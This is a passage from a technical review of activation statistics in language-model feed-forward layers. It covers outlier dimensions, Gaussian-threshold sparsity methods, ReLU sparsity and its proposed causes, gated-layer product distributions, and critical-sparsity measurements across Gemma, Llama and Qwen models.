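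According to *WaterSIC*, the outliers common in early language models have largely disappeared because of newer optimisers, better placement of normalisation layers and different learning-rate schedules. But *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports outliers in the last layer of all eight models it examined, including Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-13B. The disagreement may come partly from definitions. Macocco and colleagues called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value over 50,000 passages had a magnitude in the top 1% of values for its layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these, out of several thousand coordinates. Their magnitudes were typically at least eight standard deviations above the layer's average.

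In most of the models, these outlier dimensions make common words more likely. When Macocco and colleagues set the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12b to zero, its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and it used a wider range of words. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions had almost no effect. When they kept only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Common words are a sensible default, and the other dimensions can outweigh the outliers when a rarer word fits the context. But OPT-13b and Gemma-9b lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy without their outlier dimensions.

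These results don't explain the outliers that enter most feed-forward layers. Most of the last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers earlier in the model, and the last layer's values go directly into the prediction of the next token. Massive activations are a separate phenomenon that occurs only on certain tokens and mostly in the middle layers.

An outlier coordinate does not always give a neuron heavy tails. If the coordinate has nearly the same value on every token after normalisation, it adds a nearly constant amount to the neuron's pre-activation, which shifts the distribution without changing its shape, much as a bias would. A coordinate that is large on only some tokens can produce a tail, especially if the neuron's weight on it is large.

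### Engineering with a Gaussian assumption

Some engineers now build systems that assume Gaussian values. You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, wanted a model in which only about 8% of the feed-forward neurons are active for each token. One could sort the pre-activations and keep the largest, but finding the top values is slow on the chips used for training. A standard approximate routine made training more than ten times slower. They instead estimate a threshold from the mean and standard deviation:

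θ = mean(z) + std(z) · Q(1 − k/d)

Here z is the vector of pre-activations that go into the GELU for one token, d is its length, k is the number to keep, and Q is the quantile function of a standard Gaussian. The model has d = 13,824 and k = 1,106, so the threshold θ is Q(0.92) = 1.405 standard deviations above the mean. The layer subtracts θ from every pre-activation, replaces negative results with zero, and then applies the GELU. If the pre-activations are independent draws from one Gaussian, about 8% of them exceed θ.

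Chong You and colleagues trained such a model with the data and procedure of Google's Gemma-2 2B. The share of active neurons was close to 8% at the start, as expected with random weights, and stayed there throughout training. They also plotted the pre-activations of two tokens from one essay at four depths, and a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation matched each histogram closely.

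This supports the Gaussian approximation, but two features of the histograms weaken the evidence. First, they come from a model that used the threshold from its first training step, which may have changed the shape of its pre-activations, so an ordinary Gemma-2 could look different. Second, each histogram shows all the neurons for one token. Random weights make this distribution Gaussian for any token, much as a random rotation brought the kurtosis to 3 in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues. A single neuron could still have heavy tails across tokens.

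The steady 8% is not a sensitive test either. The table shows how many values would exceed two thresholds if the pre-activations followed other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Distribution | More than 1.405 standard deviations above the mean | More than 4 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 8.0% | 0.003% |
| Logistic | 7.3% | 0.07% |
| Laplace | 6.9% | 0.17% |
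| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 6.5% | 0.18% |

Spark Transformer sets its threshold to keep the top 8% of neurons active, assuming their values are Gaussian. If the values followed a Laplace distribution, that threshold would keep 6.9% active, which an engineer might accept. But a logistic distribution has more than 20 times as many values beyond four standard deviations as a Gaussian. Activations can therefore be close enough to Gaussian for choosing the top 8% even if their tails are much heavier.

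You and colleagues also prove a bound on the method's error for exactly Gaussian values, but it is very loose. At their model's width, it guarantees with 99% confidence only that the active share is within 28 percentage points of the target, while ordinary sampling variation would be a fraction of one point.

Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, use the Gaussian assumption to save memory. When a model generates text, it stores a key and a value vector for every earlier token. Their method discards the pairs that later tokens are unlikely to need, which requires predicting the queries that those tokens will compare with the keys. A query, like a pre-activation, is a linear projection of the normalised residual stream, though some models then normalise the query too. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, Devoto and colleagues found that both the hidden states before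 the feed-forward layers and the queries were roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. Liu and colleagues also found Gaussian-like values entering the feed-forward layers, and Laplace-like values inside them.

The evidence in *Expected Attention* is mainly histograms with a fitted Gaussian drawn over them. To score a key, the method needs the average of an exponential function of the query, which is easy to calculate for a Gaussian but would be infinite for a Student-t. Its good results in many of the tests are weak evidence about the tails, because the method only has to rank the stored key-value pairs, and a ranking can be useful even if the formula gets the tails wrong.

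Tails matter more when the aim is to estimate how often a model does something very rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes such estimates by fitting a distribution to a model's activations and sampling from it. On the hardest of its three text distributions, the estimator collapsed in 92% of cases with a Gaussian, because it seldom sampled the rare activations that mattered. It never collapsed there with a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. The choice made little difference on the other two text distributions. The researchers tuned the default of 5 degrees of freedom as a compromise for the task, so it does not measure how heavy the tails are.

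*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also compares two ways of combining Student-t coordinates, after a linear transformation that removes their correlations. The coordinates are either independent or share a tail, which makes extreme values tend to occur together. Histograms of the individual coordinates would look the same in both cases. A neuron that sums many independent coordinates would have a nearly Gaussian pre-activation, by the central limit theorem. With a shared tail and 5 degrees of freedom, every weighted sum is also a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom, so its kurtosis is 9 however many coordinates it includes.

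## Exact zeros in layers that use ReLU

In a ReLU layer, a neuron fires on a token when its pre-activation is above zero. Before training, about half the neurons fire on each token, because random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, which makes each pre-activation equally likely to be above or below zero. Any distribution that is symmetric around zero gives the same result, whatever its tails look like.

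After training, only a few per cent of neurons fire. If a neuron's pre-activation z is still roughly Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation s, its firing rate is

P(z > 0) = Φ(μ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. A firing rate of 3% requires μ/s = −1.88, so the mean must lie about 1.9 standard deviations below zero. The exact shape hardly matters here: a logistic distribution would need a shift of 1.92 standard deviations, and a Laplace distribution 1.99.

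When Li and colleagues plotted pre-activations from the first and last layers of BERT, a text model from Google, the mean started at zero and soon became negative. A neuron could reach 3% without this shift if its pre-activation were slightly negative on 97% of tokens and strongly positive on the rest, as might happen in a detector of one rare feature. Li and colleagues saw a similar shift in the first layer with GELU and with a sigmoid, but not with tanh, and the tanh network did not become sparse. Tanh turns a very negative input into −1 instead of 0, so lowering a neuron's pre-activation does not turn it off.

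A neuron's mean pre-activation can be nonzero even in a layer without biases. It equals kᵢ·x̄, where kᵢ is the neuron's key and x̄ is the average input over tokens, so it is negative whenever kᵢ points away from x̄.

### The lazy neuron measurements

Researchers had long known that ReLU networks for images produce many zeros. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) cites convolutional networks with up to 90% zeros in some layers. Li and colleagues carried out the first broad study of these zeros in transformers. In T5-Base, the share of non-zero activations fell from about 50% at the start of training to an average of 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. Layer averages ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%, and the first few and last few layers tended to be denser than those in between. The figures were almost the same on text the model had not seen in training, and changed little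 when the researchers fine-tuned a T5 model to answer questions.

Li and colleagues checked whether the same few neurons were firing on every token by recording the first encoder layer of a released T5-Base model on 409,600 tokens. A few neurons fired on about half of the tokens, but around 93.5% fired on fewer than 10%. The least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times in the sample, so none was dead. Since 99% of the neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens, at least 92% had firing rates between 1% and 10%. If a neuron's pre-activations are Gaussian, a firing rate in that range means that their mean is between 1.3 and 2.3 standard deviations below zero. The other layers looked similar.

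Larger models had a smaller percentage of active neurons. In many middle layers of a 32-layer T5, less than 1% of neurons were active, and no layer of the shallower models was that sparse. Widening the hidden vector also lowered the percentage, but it raised the number of active neurons. A wider model is therefore sparser if sparsity means the fraction of the computation that a processor can skip, but not if it means how few neurons contribute to each output.

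### Later models, layer by layer

By 2023, most newly trained language models no longer used ReLU (*ReLU Strikes Back*, 2023). Some recent ones use squared ReLU, which squares the positive values and keeps the zeros. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these zeros to save memory during training. It reports that the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% in Modded-NanoGPT, a small transformer, and averaged 92.7% in Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia model that mixes attention with another kind of sequence layer. The share in Nemotron-H-8B varied little across 256 batches of text, with a minimum of 91.8%.

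*Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (Haziza, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 84% to 98% of activations were zero in a 7-billion-parameter model, which was about as accurate as a version with gated layers. In *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026), 89.0% of pre-activations were negative in a 124-million-parameter GPT model with ReLU, and 84.2% were negative with squared ReLU.

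The table converts these shares into the shift that a Gaussian would need to match them. The conversion is rough because it assumes that all neurons in a layer have the same firing rate.

| Model | Nonlinearity | Neurons active per token | Standard deviations below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | 2.7% | 1.9 |
| Six-layer decoder (Wild and Anderson) | ReLU | 2.6–7.1% by layer | 1.5–1.9 |
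| 124-million-parameter GPT | ReLU | 11.0% | 1.2 |
| Modded-NanoGPT | Squared ReLU | 18% | 0.9 |
| 7-billion-parameter model (Haziza and colleagues) | Squared ReLU | 2–16% | 1.0–2.1 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | 7.3% | 1.5 |

T5-Base is near the sparse end, so its 2.7% is not typical of all ReLU models. The models differ in size, training data and length of training, and the table can't show how much each of these contributes to the differences in sparsity.

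The pattern across layers also varies. In the six-layer model of Wild and Anderson, the middle layers are the densest, the reverse of the pattern in T5. The table adds the layers in between to the earlier comparison of the model's first and last layers, and shows how often neurons fire within a sequence:

| Layer | Active on one token | Active somewhere in a 512-token sequence | Active somewhere in 8,192 tokens | Median firing rate within a sequence |
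|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 0.6% |

The last column covers only neurons that fire at least once in the sequence. The median such neuron fires on about 69 of the 512 tokens in the first layer and about three in the fifth. Wild and Anderson suggest that the first layer encodes information in how strongly a small, shared set of neurons fires, and that the last layers encode it more in which neurons fire. They do not test this hypothesis by examining what the neurons respond to.

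Early in training, the share of active neurons per token drops first in the last layer, then in the one before it, and so on towards the input. Wild and Anderson found no clear link between depth and the share of active neurons per token in models with 6, 10 and 14 layers. They therefore did not reproduce the depth trend seen in T5, though they did reproduce the width trend.

### Sparse firing without natural data

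One might expect neurons to fire rarely because the things they detect are rare. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the structure from the training data of a vision transformer, in three ways:

- They replaced the labels of the images with random ones. Even when every label was random, fewer than 10% of neurons were active in every layer. The early layers became sparser than with true labels and the later ones denser.
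- They replaced each image with random pixels. Again fewer than 10% of neurons were active in every layer, with the first four layers sparser than before and the last few denser.
- They generated new random images with random labels throughout training, so that the model never saw the same example twice and could not memorise any. The first four layers were again sparser than with natural images, while some middle layers had roughly 10% to 20% of their neurons active.

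In all three cases the share of active neurons ended far below the initial 50%. Sparsity does not require meaningful labels, natural images or the capacity to memorise the training set, although all three affect its level.

The experiment with unlimited data needs careful interpretation because its labels are unrelated to the images, so the model has nothing to learn. The best possible output assigns the same probabilities to every image. A neuron whose activity varies with the image can only add error, so it makes sense that training would silence it. Li and colleagues found an extreme case in networks with a single hidden layer, which guessed at chance level on unlimited random data while almost none of their neurons fired.

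With a fixed set of random images, by contrast, the share of active neurons in the same small networks was low when the network was too narrow to memorise the images, peaked when it was barely wide enough to do so, and fell as it grew wider still. A language model trained on random tokens might behave differently.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also affects sparsity. In Wild and Anderson's experiments, raising the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 cut the share of first-layer neurons that fired anywhere in a batch from 37.4% to 13.3%. At 0.005, the share rose to 19.9%. All these models learned from the same text, so the text alone cannot explain the differences.

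### Why training silences neurons

Li and colleagues suggest that the first steps of training push activations down whatever the data. Take a network whose final output is f = Σⱼ σ(zⱼ)vⱼ, with target y and squared error L = ½‖f − y‖². If neuron i is active, the derivative of the error with respect to its pre-activation is

∂L/∂zᵢ = σ(zᵢ)‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ(zⱼ)(vⱼ·vᵢ) − y·vᵢ

At initialisation the output vectors v are random, independent of each other and of the target, and have mean zero. The second and third terms therefore average to zero, while the first is always positive. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so on average it lowers zᵢ. Intuitively, an active neuron with random output weights adds noise to the answer, and lowering its activation reduces the error. An inactive ReLU neuron has a derivative of zero, so inactive neurons do not offset this average decrease. Li and colleagues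 prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

The push comes only from tokens on which the neuron is active, but it can affect other tokens too. Each step subtracts a positive multiple of the input x from the neuron's key, which lowers the neuron's pre-activation on every token whose input has a positive inner product with x. If the inputs share a large common component, this happens on most tokens, and the whole distribution shifts down.

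The proof covers only the last layer and the first training step. After that step, the output weights depend on the targets and the averages are no longer zero. Shvetsov and colleagues extend the result to every layer of a plain ReLU network at initialisation. For a given input, they combine all the later layers into one matrix. The output vectors in this matrix are correlated, but their inner products are non-negative on average, so the expected derivative stays positive. In layers whose inputs are ReLU outputs, and hence never negative, this pushes the weights down as well. Shvetsov and colleagues call this effect negative weight drift. When they trained a network on pure Gaussian noise, they observed it in every layer except the first, whose inputs had not passed through a ReLU.

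They present this drift as the precise cause of activation sparsity, but this explanation applies less well to transformers. A transformer's feed-forward layer reads the normalised residual stream, whose coordinates take both signs, so in this respect it resembles the first layer that did not drift. The gradient could still turn a neuron's key away from the average input, which would lower its pre-activations without making its weights negative overall.

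Shvetsov and colleagues also report that subtracting a mean during normalisation suppresses the drift. Batch normalisation, which centres each neuron separately, clearly has this effect, as only 43.6% of pre-activations were negative in their convolutional network. But layer normalisation, which centres each token's vector, barely changed the share of negative values in a plain network (68.6%, compared with 70.8% without normalisation). Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, and the one that Li and colleagues trained had only 6.3% of its neurons active.

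### Flat minima and robustness

*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposes an explanation that covers the whole of training. The noise in stochastic gradient descent tends to drive networks towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The paper proposes that sparse firing is a necessary step towards robustness to changes in the weights and hidden features. An inactive ReLU neuron gives some protection, because a small change to its key leaves its output at zero.

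Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turn this idea into an equation. For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to an active neuron's key is gᵢx, where gᵢ is the derivative with respect to the neuron's activation. For an inactive neuron it is zero. The squared length of the gradient for the whole matrix K is therefore ‖x‖² Σ gᵢ², summed over the active neurons. After normalisation, ‖x‖² equals n, the number of coordinates. Rearranging gives the number of active neurons:

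A = ‖∂L/∂K‖² / (n · average of gᵢ² over active neurons)

For the cross-entropy loss, the average squared gradient in the numerator equals the sum of two curvature terms. Peng and colleagues call this sum augmented flatness, and a lower value means a flatter minimum. Gradients from different tokens can partly cancel, so Peng and colleagues define the measure on a hypothetical network in which every token has its own copy of K.

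Unlike the gradient argument, this equation holds for deep networks and at every training step. But it also holds for a network at initialisation with half its neurons active, so it cannot by itself explain why sparsity increases. The explanation depends on how the numerator and denominator change during training, which Peng and colleagues measured in vision transformers. Augmented flatness rose, so the networks became less flat by this measure, but the denominator rose faster. This is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that networks become sparse because they find flatter minima. Sparsity also declined somewhat late in training on the larger dataset.

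Their interventions are better evidence. They gave different tokens different biases, kept the inputs to the feed-forward layers large, and modified the activation function, all of which should lower the ratio. In image classification and language modelling, these changes improved sparsity at inference by at least 36% relative to ordinary transformers. This suggests that changing the quantities in the equation can increase sparsity, though it does not show that ordinary training produces sparsity for the same reason.

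Experiments that force activations to be sparser give some support to the link with robustness. When Li and colleagues kept only the 128 largest activations per token in a vision transformer, its accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise rose from 39.5% to 42.3%, and its accuracy on clean images barely changed. So sparser activations can make a network more robust, but this doesn't establish that pressure towards robustness causes the sparsity.

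### What sparse firing implies about features

None of these explanations requires the data to have sparse features. Sparse firing also appears in networks trained on noise, so the 2.7% in T5-Base is weak evidence that only a few features of language are active on each token. The negative biases in the toy models of superposition would produce this kind of downward shift, but so would the gradient early in training.

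A defender of sparse features can answer that sparsity may have different causes in different networks. Neurons in a network trained on unlimited noise can become inactive because they have nothing useful to contribute, while a language model has to predict text with the few that still fire. The data also affected sparsity in the control experiments, where some middle layers were sparser with natural images than with unlimited noise. And the inactive neurons in a language model are not a random selection. Wild and Anderson took the neurons that did not fire in one batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the last 95% of training. This did not reduce accuracy, but performance collapsed when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

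This answer shows that sparse features could play a role despite the controls, but it doesn't show that the firing rate measures them. Nor is it enough that different tokens activate different neurons, because random keys with a high threshold would produce that too. It would be stronger evidence of sparse features if the tokens that activate a neuron had something in common, such as coming from medical texts.

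Having few active neurons also doesn't limit a layer to few active features. Li and colleagues found that T5 performed almost as well when they kept only the 64 largest activations per token. In a layer with 3,072 neurons, the choice of which 64 are active can carry about 440 bits, even ignoring their strengths. In principle, that could specify 440 independent yes-or-no features, each present on half of all tokens, which is as far from sparse as such features can be.

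## Near-zero values in gated layers

In the gated layers of most recent language models, almost no activation is exactly zero, so nobody can count inactive neurons as in a ReLU layer. In the notation that most papers use, a gated layer computes

FF(x) = W_d((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x))

The matrices W_u, W_g and W_d are the U, G and V of the earlier formula, and σ is usually SiLU or GELU. Each neuron has two keys, a row of W_u and a row of W_g, which give the weighted sums u and g respectively. Its activation is u·σ(g), where u is the up-projection and σ(g) is the gate.

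### From two Gaussians to a product

Both u and g are weighted sums of the normalised residual stream, so each should be roughly Gaussian. The layer applies SiLU to g but not to u. SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps all negative values to between −0.28 and 0. If g is a standard Gaussian, about two thirds of the gate's outputs lie between −0.28 and 0.28.

The product is more concentrated around zero than either factor, because it is small whenever one of them is small. It also has heavier tails, because occasionally both are large. Suppose that u and g are independent standard Gaussians, and leave out the nonlinearity for the moment. The moments of independent variables multiply, so the product has variance 1·1 = 1 and fourth moment 3·3 = 9, and its kurtosis is

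9/1² = 9

With a ReLU gate, half of the products are exactly zero. This halves both moments, and the kurtosis doubles:

(9/2)/(1/2)² = 18

A SiLU gate has no such simple formula, but numerical integration gives a kurtosis of about 22, which depends on the scale of g. If the scale is very small, SiLU(g) is close to g/2 and the kurtosis returns to 9. If it is very large, SiLU behaves like ReLU and the kurtosis approaches 18.

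| Variable | Exactly zero | Within 0.1 standard deviations of zero | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0% | 8% | 3 |
| Laplace | 0% | 13% | 6 |
| Product of two Gaussians | 0% | 22% | 9 |
| Gaussian times a SiLU gate | 0% | 27% | about 22 |
| Gaussian times a ReLU gate | 50% | 58% | 18 |

Both factors in these products vary on every token, and multiplying them produces a sharp peak and heavy tails even though no rare event is involved.

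### When the gate and the projection are related

The benchmarks assume independence, and the weights give this some support. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the two keys of every neuron in 12 models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. For most neurons the keys were close to orthogonal, though almost every layer had many outliers.

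Orthogonal keys give independent values of u and g only if the inputs spread evenly in all directions, which real inputs do not. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose two keys are nearly orthogonal yet seem to detect the same concept, a pattern they call double checking. In two dimensions, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both have a cosine of about 0.7 with the direction (1, 1). With these keys, u and g are both positive in only a quarter of the plane, whereas with identical keys they would both be positive in half of it. Double checking thus makes a neuron more selective, and u and g can still rise together on tokens that match the concept it detects.

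For two standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the product has a mean of ρ instead of zero, and its kurtosis is

3 + 6(1 + 6ρ² + ρ⁴)/(1 + ρ²)²

This rises from 9 at ρ = 0 to 12.8 at ρ = 0.5 and 15 at ρ = 1, where the product is a square and so is never negative.

A few neurons come close to that extreme. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to one or two early blocks, where certain neurons have two highly collinear keys and unusually large entries in W_d. On the tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU changes its input very little, so the layer in effect squares the input's projection onto a single direction. The independent benchmark fails badly for these neurons, which contribute some of the largest values in a pooled histogram.

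### Why both signs matter

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector to the residual stream or do nothing. A gated neuron can also subtract it, since u can be negative while the gate is open. Because SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, a closed gate still lets through a small multiple of u with its sign reversed. The activation is therefore positive when u and g are both positive or both negative, and these two cases can occur in quite different contexts.

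One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows that small values can be meaningful. Its output vector points towards the word "again", and both of its keys point away from it. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded its values on about 20 million tokens. On 67.7% of them, g was positive and u negative, which makes the neuron push against "again". This is surprising because the keys are similar, so u and g should usually have the same sign. Both were negative on 17.3% of tokens. The largest activations in this second group were the easiest to interpret, since they often came where "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once". They never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's values over all tokens ranged from −5.12 to 3.48.

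A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would miss this behaviour. Replacing SiLU with ReLU would remove it completely, and a magnitude cutoff would tend to remove it before removing the neuron's less interpretable values. However, this example covers only one neuron, and Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that they chose their case studies for their interpretability.

Reversing the signs of a neuron's row of W_u and its column of W_d mirrors the histogram of its activations but leaves the model's output unchanged. The direction of a gated neuron's skew is therefore arbitrary, though the sign of g is not, because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

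### Histograms from Llama and Qwen

While developing TEAL, a method for removing small activations without retraining, Liu and colleagues plotted histograms for three blocks of Llama-3-8B. They found that the inputs were roughly Gaussian and the products roughly Laplace-distributed. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for one layer of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where the products were sharply peaked and closer to a Laplace distribution than to a Gaussian.

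Liu and colleagues observe that the weights of language models are typically Gaussian, and that multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian matrix gives a generalised Laplace distribution. They do not claim that this explains these shapes, and they add that weights and activations are clearly not independent in practice.

Even with independence, the observation would not explain the histograms. Each entry of the matrix product has the same kurtosis as the output of a two-layer linear network, 3(1 + 2/n), where n is the number of input coordinates. For n = 2, the kurtosis is 6 and the distribution is exactly Laplace. For the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3-8B, it is 3.0015, too close to the Gaussian value of 3 for a histogram to show the difference. Normalisation removes this small excess because it fixes the length of the input vector.

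Multiplication by the gate is a more plausible explanation for the Laplacian-like shape. The product of two independent Gaussians has a density with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall roughly exponentially, so on a logarithmic scale it looks much like the tent shape of a Laplace distribution. Pooling neurons with different scales could also contribute. Both papers compared their histograms only with Gaussian and Laplace curves, so "Laplacian-like" means that the Laplace curve fits better than the Gaussian. It would be useful to add the density of a Gaussian times a SiLU gate to these plots, separately for each neuron.

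### How much a model can do without

Without exact zeros, one can still measure how many values can be set to zero before the model gets worse. Szatkowski and colleagues choose these values with a rule called top-p. For each vector, the rule keeps the largest entries by absolute value until they make up at least a share p of the vector's summed magnitude, and sets the rest to zero. For example, the entries of (10, 5, 3, 1, 1) sum to 20. With p = 0.9, the kept entries must sum to at least 18, so the rule keeps the first three and sets the last two to zero. This gives a sparsity of 40% while removing only 10% of the magnitude.

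For a range of values of p, they apply the same p to every layer and measure the average sparsity and the model's accuracy on nine question-answering and language tasks. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. A rule that keeps a fixed number of entries gave very similar curves. The table shows the critical sparsity of pretrained models when they apply the rule to one part of the layer at a time.

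| Model | Input x | Up-projection | Gate | Activations (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 29% | 33% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35% | 40% | 29% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 42% | 42% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51% | 42% | 53% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28% | 29% | 27% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 37% | 26% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 31% | 28% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 42% | 29% | 17% | 47% |
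| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 40% | 36% | 26% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 39% | 43% | 40% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 43% | 37% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 47% | 52% | 48% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54% | 52% | 40% | 66% |

The product has the highest critical sparsity in every model, and the gate has the lowest in nine of the 13. A small gate value can still matter if it multiplies a large up-projection, because setting it to zero removes the whole product. *Prox* similarly argues that methods that choose neurons by the gate alone or the up-projection alone rank them wrongly, since each uses only part of the product. When the researchers ranked neurons by the exact product instead, they could remove 70% of them in most of their ten models while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by less than 3%.

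Larger models generally have a higher critical sparsity, and the trend is clearest in Gemma. It is uneven in Qwen, where the 3B model can lose a larger share of its products than the 32B model. Further training to follow instructions raised the critical sparsity of the products from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B and from 52% to 62% in Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it in four of the six Qwen models, including a drop from 71% to 60% in the 3B model.

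Szatkowski and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward layer with many separate ones, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128. Its experts' critical sparsity was at least comparable to that of dense models, even though the model already skips most experts on each token. Some experts were far above the average of their layer. Critical sparsity also varied little between tasks, perhaps because differences average out over many experts. In a smaller mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-7B-A1B, critical sparsity was lower and the experts were more alike.

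Diffusion language models fill in a masked text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. One of them, LLaDA-8B, has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B. The critical sparsity of its products depends strongly on the task:

| Task | Critical sparsity |
|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 83% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 81% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation) | 71% |
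| MMLU (exam questions) | 69% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 51% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 68% |

Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model, LLaDA, can lose substantially more than the Llama model of the same size, which averaged 52%. However, the two models' averages come from different sets of tasks. The researchers describe LLaDA's advantage as slight on the three tasks where they compared the models directly.

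TEAL's results show the same dependence on the task. Liu and colleagues removed small values throughout Llama-3-8B, including the attention layers, and describe the loss in performance at 40% to 50% sparsity as minimal. At 50%, accuracy on PIQA fell from 80.8% to 78.9%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.8% to 38.1%. A mathematical answer usually takes many steps, and one error can make it wrong. Removing values from the first few tokens of a text also did much more damage than removing them from later ones.

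### From removable values to active features

A critical sparsity of 70% does not by itself show that only a few features are active on each token. That conclusion combines three claims: that most values are small, that the model can do without them, and that they are small because few features are present. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the next.

Small activations are not always safe to remove. Multiplying a neuron's row of W_u by a small constant and dividing its column of W_d by the same constant shrinks its activations without changing the model's output, so a single cutoff for the whole layer can delete an important neuron. In a milder case, some of the most meaningful activations of the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B are among its smaller ones, so a cutoff could remove them.

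Nor do removable values have to come from a distribution with an unusual concentration near zero. The inputs to Llama's feed-forward layers look Gaussian, yet Llama 3.1 8B can lose 37% of them. Liu and colleagues derive a formula that makes this unsurprising. If the inputs and weights are independent Gaussians, removing the smallest share s of the inputs changes the output by a relative error of

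√(s − 2tφ(t))

where t is the cutoff in standard deviations and φ is the density of a standard Gaussian. Removing the smallest half gives an error of 27%. Removing a random half would give 71%. The smallest half of the entries contributes only 7% of the vector's squared length, even though nothing about the vector is sparse.

The top-p rule has the same property. With p = 0.9, it removes about 35% of the entries of a Gaussian vector, 41% for a Laplace vector, 48% for a product of two independent Gaussians, 51% for a Gaussian times a SiLU gate, and 74% for a Gaussian times a ReLU gate. Several of the measured values lie in this range, so what the same rule would remove from a dense vector is a more relevant baseline for a critical sparsity of 50% than zero.

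The right baseline depends on p, and the p at which accuracy starts to fall differs between models. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models stay accurate with a smaller share of the summed magnitude. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the sparsity of a Gaussian vector from 35% to 50%, and of a Laplace vector from 41% to 56%, without changing either distribution. So at least part of the increase in critical sparsity with model size could come from larger models being less sensitive to error, rather than from their activations being more concentrated near zero. Comparing the sparsity of small and large models at the same p would help separate these explanations.

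Outliers can distort the comparison too. Suppose a Gaussian vector gains one extra entry whose magnitude equals that of all the others combined. Keeping 90% of the new total requires keeping only 80% of the original entries' total magnitude, so the rule again removes 50% of the entries instead of 35%, even though the original values haven't changed. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that massive activations cause the unusually high sparsity in a few layers, especially in the gates of Gemma 3 27B.

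The number of active features is even harder to infer, because the distribution of activations need not depend on it. In a gated layer with random Gaussian weights, u and g are Gaussian across the neurons, with the same variance for every normalised token. This holds whether x is the direction of a single active feature or the sum of a thousand, so two such tokens have the same expected histogram, kurtosis and top-p sparsity. Training makes the weights depend on the data, so the activations of a real layer may well reflect how many features are active. Working out that number would still require knowing how the neurons' keys line up with the features, which can't be determined from a histogram or a critical sparsity.

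## How single neurons behave across many tokens

A histogram of one neuron's activations over a large body of text typically has a tall peak at or near zero and a long tail. In layers with ReLU or GELU, the tail is on the right, and the nonlinearity can produce this shape by itself. If a neuron's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian and it fires on 3% of tokens, its activations after ReLU have a skewness of about 11 and a kurtosis of about 140, even though the active tokens are just the top 3% of a bell curve rather than a separate group. Pre-activations are therefore more informative about single neurons, because a tail in their distribution can't come from the nonlinearity.

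### Shapes before the nonlinearity

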